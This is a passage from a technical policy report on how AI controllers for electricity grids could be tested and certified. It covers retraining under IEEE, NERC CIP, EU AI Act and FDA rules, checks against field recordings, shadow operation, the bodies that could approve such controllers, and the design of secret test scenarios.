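IEEE 2800.2, the procedure for assessing inverter plants, calls for verification after any substantial change. The transmission owner or operator defines what counts as substantial, according to Matevosyan, chief engineer at ESIG, who described the draft in March 2025. The plant's owner updates the model, and engineers review the change to decide whether to repeat the design evaluation, the commissioning tests or the checks on the model. The procedure is flexible enough to cover retraining, but two operators could treat the same update differently.

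Strict rules can also discourage improvements. In DOE i2X FIRST's *NERC Milestone 3 Update* (2025), Miguel Cova Acosta of the turbine manufacturer Vestas says that current practice deters developers from updating plant models, because an update may mean new studies and a delayed connection. If every retraining required the full set of tests, a supplier might leave a known weakness unfixed.

NERC's mandatory cyber security rules, the CIP standards, deal with software changes more directly. *CIP-010-4* requires a utility to record a baseline for each control system with a high or medium impact on the grid, listing its operating system or firmware, installed software, open network ports and security patches. The utility has to authorise any departure from the baseline and then verify that the required security controls still work. For high-impact systems, it also has to test changes beforehand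 where feasible and look for unauthorised ones at least every 35 days. These steps don't require the utility to check whether the controller still keeps voltage within limits.

A new version will narrow the rule. In March, FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved 11 revised CIP standards. They take effect in 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). One of them, NERC's *CIP-010-5*, drops the baseline list. Utilities will instead have to authorise changes that affect how a security control behaves, such as a login or malware protection, and each utility will define which changes those are. The examples include software updates, but a new weights file that doesn't affect security could fall outside the rule.

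The EU's 2024 AI Act covers how an AI system performs. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is either a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements, or a change of intended purpose. If a system keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

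The Act's high-risk list includes safety components in the supply of electricity. Its preamble describes these as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. An AI system that guards a transformer against overheating might therefore qualify more easily than one that dispatches a whole region. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

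The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed system for approving changes in advance. Since December 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to include a change plan in its application for a medical device. For AI devices, the plan describes the intended modifications, how the manufacturer will retrain and test each new version, and the risks involved. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The agency issued its final guidance on change plans for AI devices in December 2024.

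A plan for a grid controller could allow its neural network to be retrained monthly, at a fixed size and on data from named feeders, provided each new version passes 30,000 newly drawn scenarios. This would cover retraining, which the supplier schedules, but not changes outside the supplier's control, such as new power plants nearby. The plan would therefore also need to require re-testing based on the state of the grid.

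The rules would treat a retrained network, with no other change, as follows:

| Rule | Consequence of retraining |
|---|---|
| IEEE 2800.2 | Verification, if the transmission owner or operator considers the change substantial |
| CIP-010-4 | Authorisation and a check of security controls, if the utility counts weights as installed software |
| CIP-010-5 | Probably none, unless a security control changes too |
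| EU AI Act | New assessment if the change was unplanned and affects compliance |
| FDA change plan | No new application if the version meets the plan's criteria |

### Checking simulations against field recordings

Real disturbances test a certificate's assumptions in ways a supplier cannot arrange. Two NERC standards should make evidence from these events more common at inverter plants. PRC-028 covers disturbance monitoring, and PRC-030 covers later checks on how the plant performed. FERC approved both in February 2025, and PRC-028 took effect that April. According to DOE i2X FIRST, FERC set no date for PRC-030 at the time because that standard depends on the ride-through standard PRC-029, which was still awaiting approval.

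If a recording includes the controller's inputs and actions as well as the grid's voltages and currents, engineers can locate an error in three steps:

1. They feed the recorded inputs to the certified copy of the controller. If its actions differ from the recorded ones, the unit in the field does not match the copy.
2. They apply the recorded disturbance and actions to the grid model. If the simulated voltages and flows differ from the measurements, the grid model is wrong.
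3. They run the controller and the model together in closed loop and compare the whole sequence with the recording.

Skipping to the third step could hide two errors that cancel each other out. The first step also requires a log with accurate time stamps and the model version, which an ordinary disturbance recorder might not provide.

A mismatch between the simulation and the field record is usually more informative than a match. If a plant trips in the field but stays connected in the simulation, the model is wrong for similar faults, and testers have to rerun every scenario that relied on it. A match during a mild voltage dip is only weak evidence that the model is accurate for a deep one. Small events can still give warning of a problem, as the first oscillation at Hornsea did.

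Recordings of disturbances can also reduce routine testing. Matevosyan explains that if engineers use a disturbance to validate the plant's model and reassess its conformity, the interval until the next periodic test starts again. In one example, this happens after 15 months, once the plant has recorded both a voltage and a frequency event. Texas RE reports that NERC is drafting a guideline on monitoring, model validation and periodic tests after commissioning, including a section on complex plant controls.

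PRC-028 and PRC-030 apply to power plants, including batteries. A regional AI controller that opens switches and dispatches other companies' equipment is not a plant, so its certificate would need its own recording requirements.

### Operating without control authority, then with a little

A utility can collect field evidence before it lets a new controller act. In shadow operation, the new controller receives live measurements and records the commands it would issue, while the existing controller stays in control. This tests the new controller against real sensor errors, missing messages and combinations of weather and load that the simulations left out.

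Shadow operation cannot show how the controller's actions would have affected the grid. Suppose the controller proposes discharging a battery to relieve an overloaded line. Nobody discharges the battery, so the line stays overloaded and the controller repeats its proposal for the next ten minutes. Engineers can simulate how the grid would have responded from the recorded starting state, but the result then depends on the grid model again. If an operator follows a recommendation of the kind ERCOT envisages, the grid does change, and engineers can observe the effect.

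Field evidence also accumulates slowly. By the formula for clean runs, a utility needs 299 disturbances without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 100. At one disturbance a week, a single controller would take almost six years. Two hundred identical controllers would together take less than two weeks, but disturbances caused by the same storm are not independent tests.

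Retraining limits this evidence further. In a month, the 200 controllers would meet about 870 disturbances, enough to rule out a failure probability above roughly 1 in 290. If the supplier replaces the weights every month, shadow operation can never give a tighter bound for any one version.

In the next stage, the utility gives the controller limited authority. Capping the controller's actions is a better test than scaling them down, at least for faults like the instability in the original voltage loop. Without the slowing-down, and with k = 10 and X = 0.15, that loop is unstable because kX is 1.5. If engineers divide every action by ten, kX falls to 0.15 and the voltage settles, so the engineers miss the fault. If they instead cap the response at 5% of the controller's rating and leave it otherwise unchanged, the voltage keeps swinging by up to 0.05 × 0.15, or 0.75%, in either direction,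 which is small enough to be safe but large enough to measure.

A utility should set the conditions for each increase in the controller's authority in advance. These might include a minimum number of disturbances handled, a maximum rate of interventions by the fallback and no unexplained differences from the simulation. Stewart and colleagues suggest matching the level of automation to the consequences of an error. More automation is acceptable for customer energy reports, while autonomous protection may need a fallback and a manual mode even after a successful trial.

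### Who can approve an AI controller today

Who approves an AI controller depends on where it is installed. If it is inside a small inverter, a laboratory such as UL Solutions or Intertek can certify the inverter under UL 1741, but the certificate covers the controller's behaviour only in the standard tests. For a large power plant, the grid operator decides whether to accept the plant's model and allow the connection. A utility approves controllers on its own network and is accountable to NERC or a state commission for the results.

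NERC certifies control-room operators but not the software they use. Its 2024 paper on AI in real-time operations recommends that operators have the final say. This works for a dispatch program that acts every five minutes. But when a controller acts within a few cycles, operators can only set its limits in advance and switch it off afterwards, so their authority cannot replace testing.

Later action in the United States has mostly concerned computers that draw power from the grid, not AI that controls it. In July 2026, FERC directed NERC to write mandatory standards for "computational loads" such as data centres, as *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026) explains. NERC filed proposals in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). These measures cover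 the loads' electricity use and their response to disturbances.

FERC staff found AI tools in their 2026 security audits, and Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* reports that such tools are increasingly common on networks covered by the CIP standards. The auditors treated the tools as a question of who or what has access to critical systems, and found them generally under control. They also found affiliates and outside companies controlling several operators' power plants from a single point. Together the plants met the threshold for medium impact, but each operator had rated its own as low. A supplier that ran one AI controller for many small plants could avoid CIP-010 in the same way, because the standard exempts companies with only low-impact systems.

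Existing guidance mostly asks utilities to manage AI themselves. *Artificial Intelligence*, a Texas RE presentation (Dziho, 2026), describes AI as a moderate risk and recommends fitting it into the current NERC and CIP frameworks. Those frameworks contain little about AI, since most of the CIP standards predate generative AI and neither permit nor prohibit it, according to a post on Energy Central. The US cyber security agency CISA has published principles for AI in industrial control that include safety oversight and failsafe practices (Wills, *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants*), but neither these principles nor Texas RE's advice provides for approval of AI systems.

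The EU's AI Act does not guarantee independent approval of AI in electricity supply either, because it lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment itself.

UL and IEEE have schemes for AI or autonomous products, but neither designed them for the grid. Under UL 4600, written mainly for self-driving vehicles, a developer prepares a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. The format would suit an AI controller, although someone would still have to set the limits and scenarios. IEEE's CertifAIEd programme assesses ethical qualities such as transparency, accountability, privacy and bias, so a controller could do well in it and still overload a line.

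### Idaho's test programme and New York's inquiry

Idaho National Laboratory is closer to offering a technical test. It modelled its AI programme, TAIGR, on CyTRICS, in which the Department of Energy tests industrial control systems for security weaknesses. Huffman writes that experts from utilities, national laboratories and the federal government will review the methods, and that NERC, EPRI and other bodies are helping to shape the programme. A related federally funded project, AMARANTH, studies the safety and resilience of AI. TAIGR is voluntary, so a supplier with a weak product can stay away, but a utility could make a TAIGR test a condition of purchase.

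The laboratory also publishes a self-assessment guide for utilities, Idaho National Laboratory's *COGNITO*. It has five steps:

1. The utility identifies problems that AI might solve.
2. It chooses applications from a catalogue arranged by risk and technical maturity.
3. It assesses its own data, staff, budget and risks.
4. It describes the planned system, with measures of success and criteria for moving from pilot to production.
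5. It selects safeguards such as manual overrides, monitoring and redundancy.

The guide produces a risk score from 1 to 45, based on nine types of consequence, including safety and continuity of service. The utility answers the questions itself, so a good score shows that the utility has considered the risks, not that the controller works. The third and fourth steps could still supply much of what a certifier would ask for.

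In September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses and disclose their procedures for managing them, according to Utility Dive (2026). The commission said the extent of AI in utility operations was unclear, and listed misconfiguration, cyber attacks and "functional brittleness" among the risks. It will compare the procedures with commonly accepted frameworks for AI governance.

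The order defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. Read literally, this definition covers conventional optimisers as well as neural networks. A broad inventory is useful because optimisers raise some of the same problems, but the commission will have to separate controllers that act on the grid from programs that sort customer emails. The inquiry reviews procedures and does not test any controller.

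### Scenarios the developer has not seen

Whoever approves a controller needs to test it on scenarios that its developer has not used. Suppose a controller fails 1 of 1,000 published scenarios and 30 of 1,000 new ones drawn from the same distribution. The developer has probably fitted the controller to the published set, and a buyer who saw only the published result would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of about 30.

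Keeping the scenarios secret is not enough if the developer can try repeatedly. A controller with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of getting through 2,995 random scenarios without a failure. If a supplier submits a new but equally bad version every month, the chance that at least one passes within a year is

1 − 0.95^12 = 46%

To bring this back to 5%, the certifier would have to raise the number of scenarios per attempt to about 5,500. It should also draw new scenarios for each attempt, because the supplier can learn something about a fixed set even if it is told only whether it passed or failed.

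Computing time is a serious objection to detailed electromagnetic transient (EMT) simulations. A hundred machines can run 30,000 scenarios in five hours if each takes one minute. If each EMT run takes 30 minutes, the same test takes over six days, and testing fifty products with monthly updates would need more than ten times as many machines. Certifiers could reserve EMT simulation for fast controllers and for scenarios that a simpler simulator shows to be close to a limit. People also have to build the scenarios and check that at least one controller can survive each one, and automation speeds up this work less.

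Grid operators restrict access to detailed grid models because an attacker could use them to choose targets, and suppliers don't want competitors to obtain their controllers' weights. A certifier can run a sealed copy of the controller on its own computers, so that neither the operator nor the supplier sees the other's data. Engineers already work with plant models that run the manufacturer's real code without revealing it. But mathematical verification of a neural network requires its weights, so a supplier that wants credit for a proof would have to disclose them to the certifier under contract.

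Suppliers can also object that a secret test gives them no way to challenge an unfair scenario or repair a real fault. The certifier could answer this by releasing each scenario the controller failed, along with a reference controller's result on it. A released scenario can no longer serve as a secret test, so the scheme would need a budget for writing replacements.
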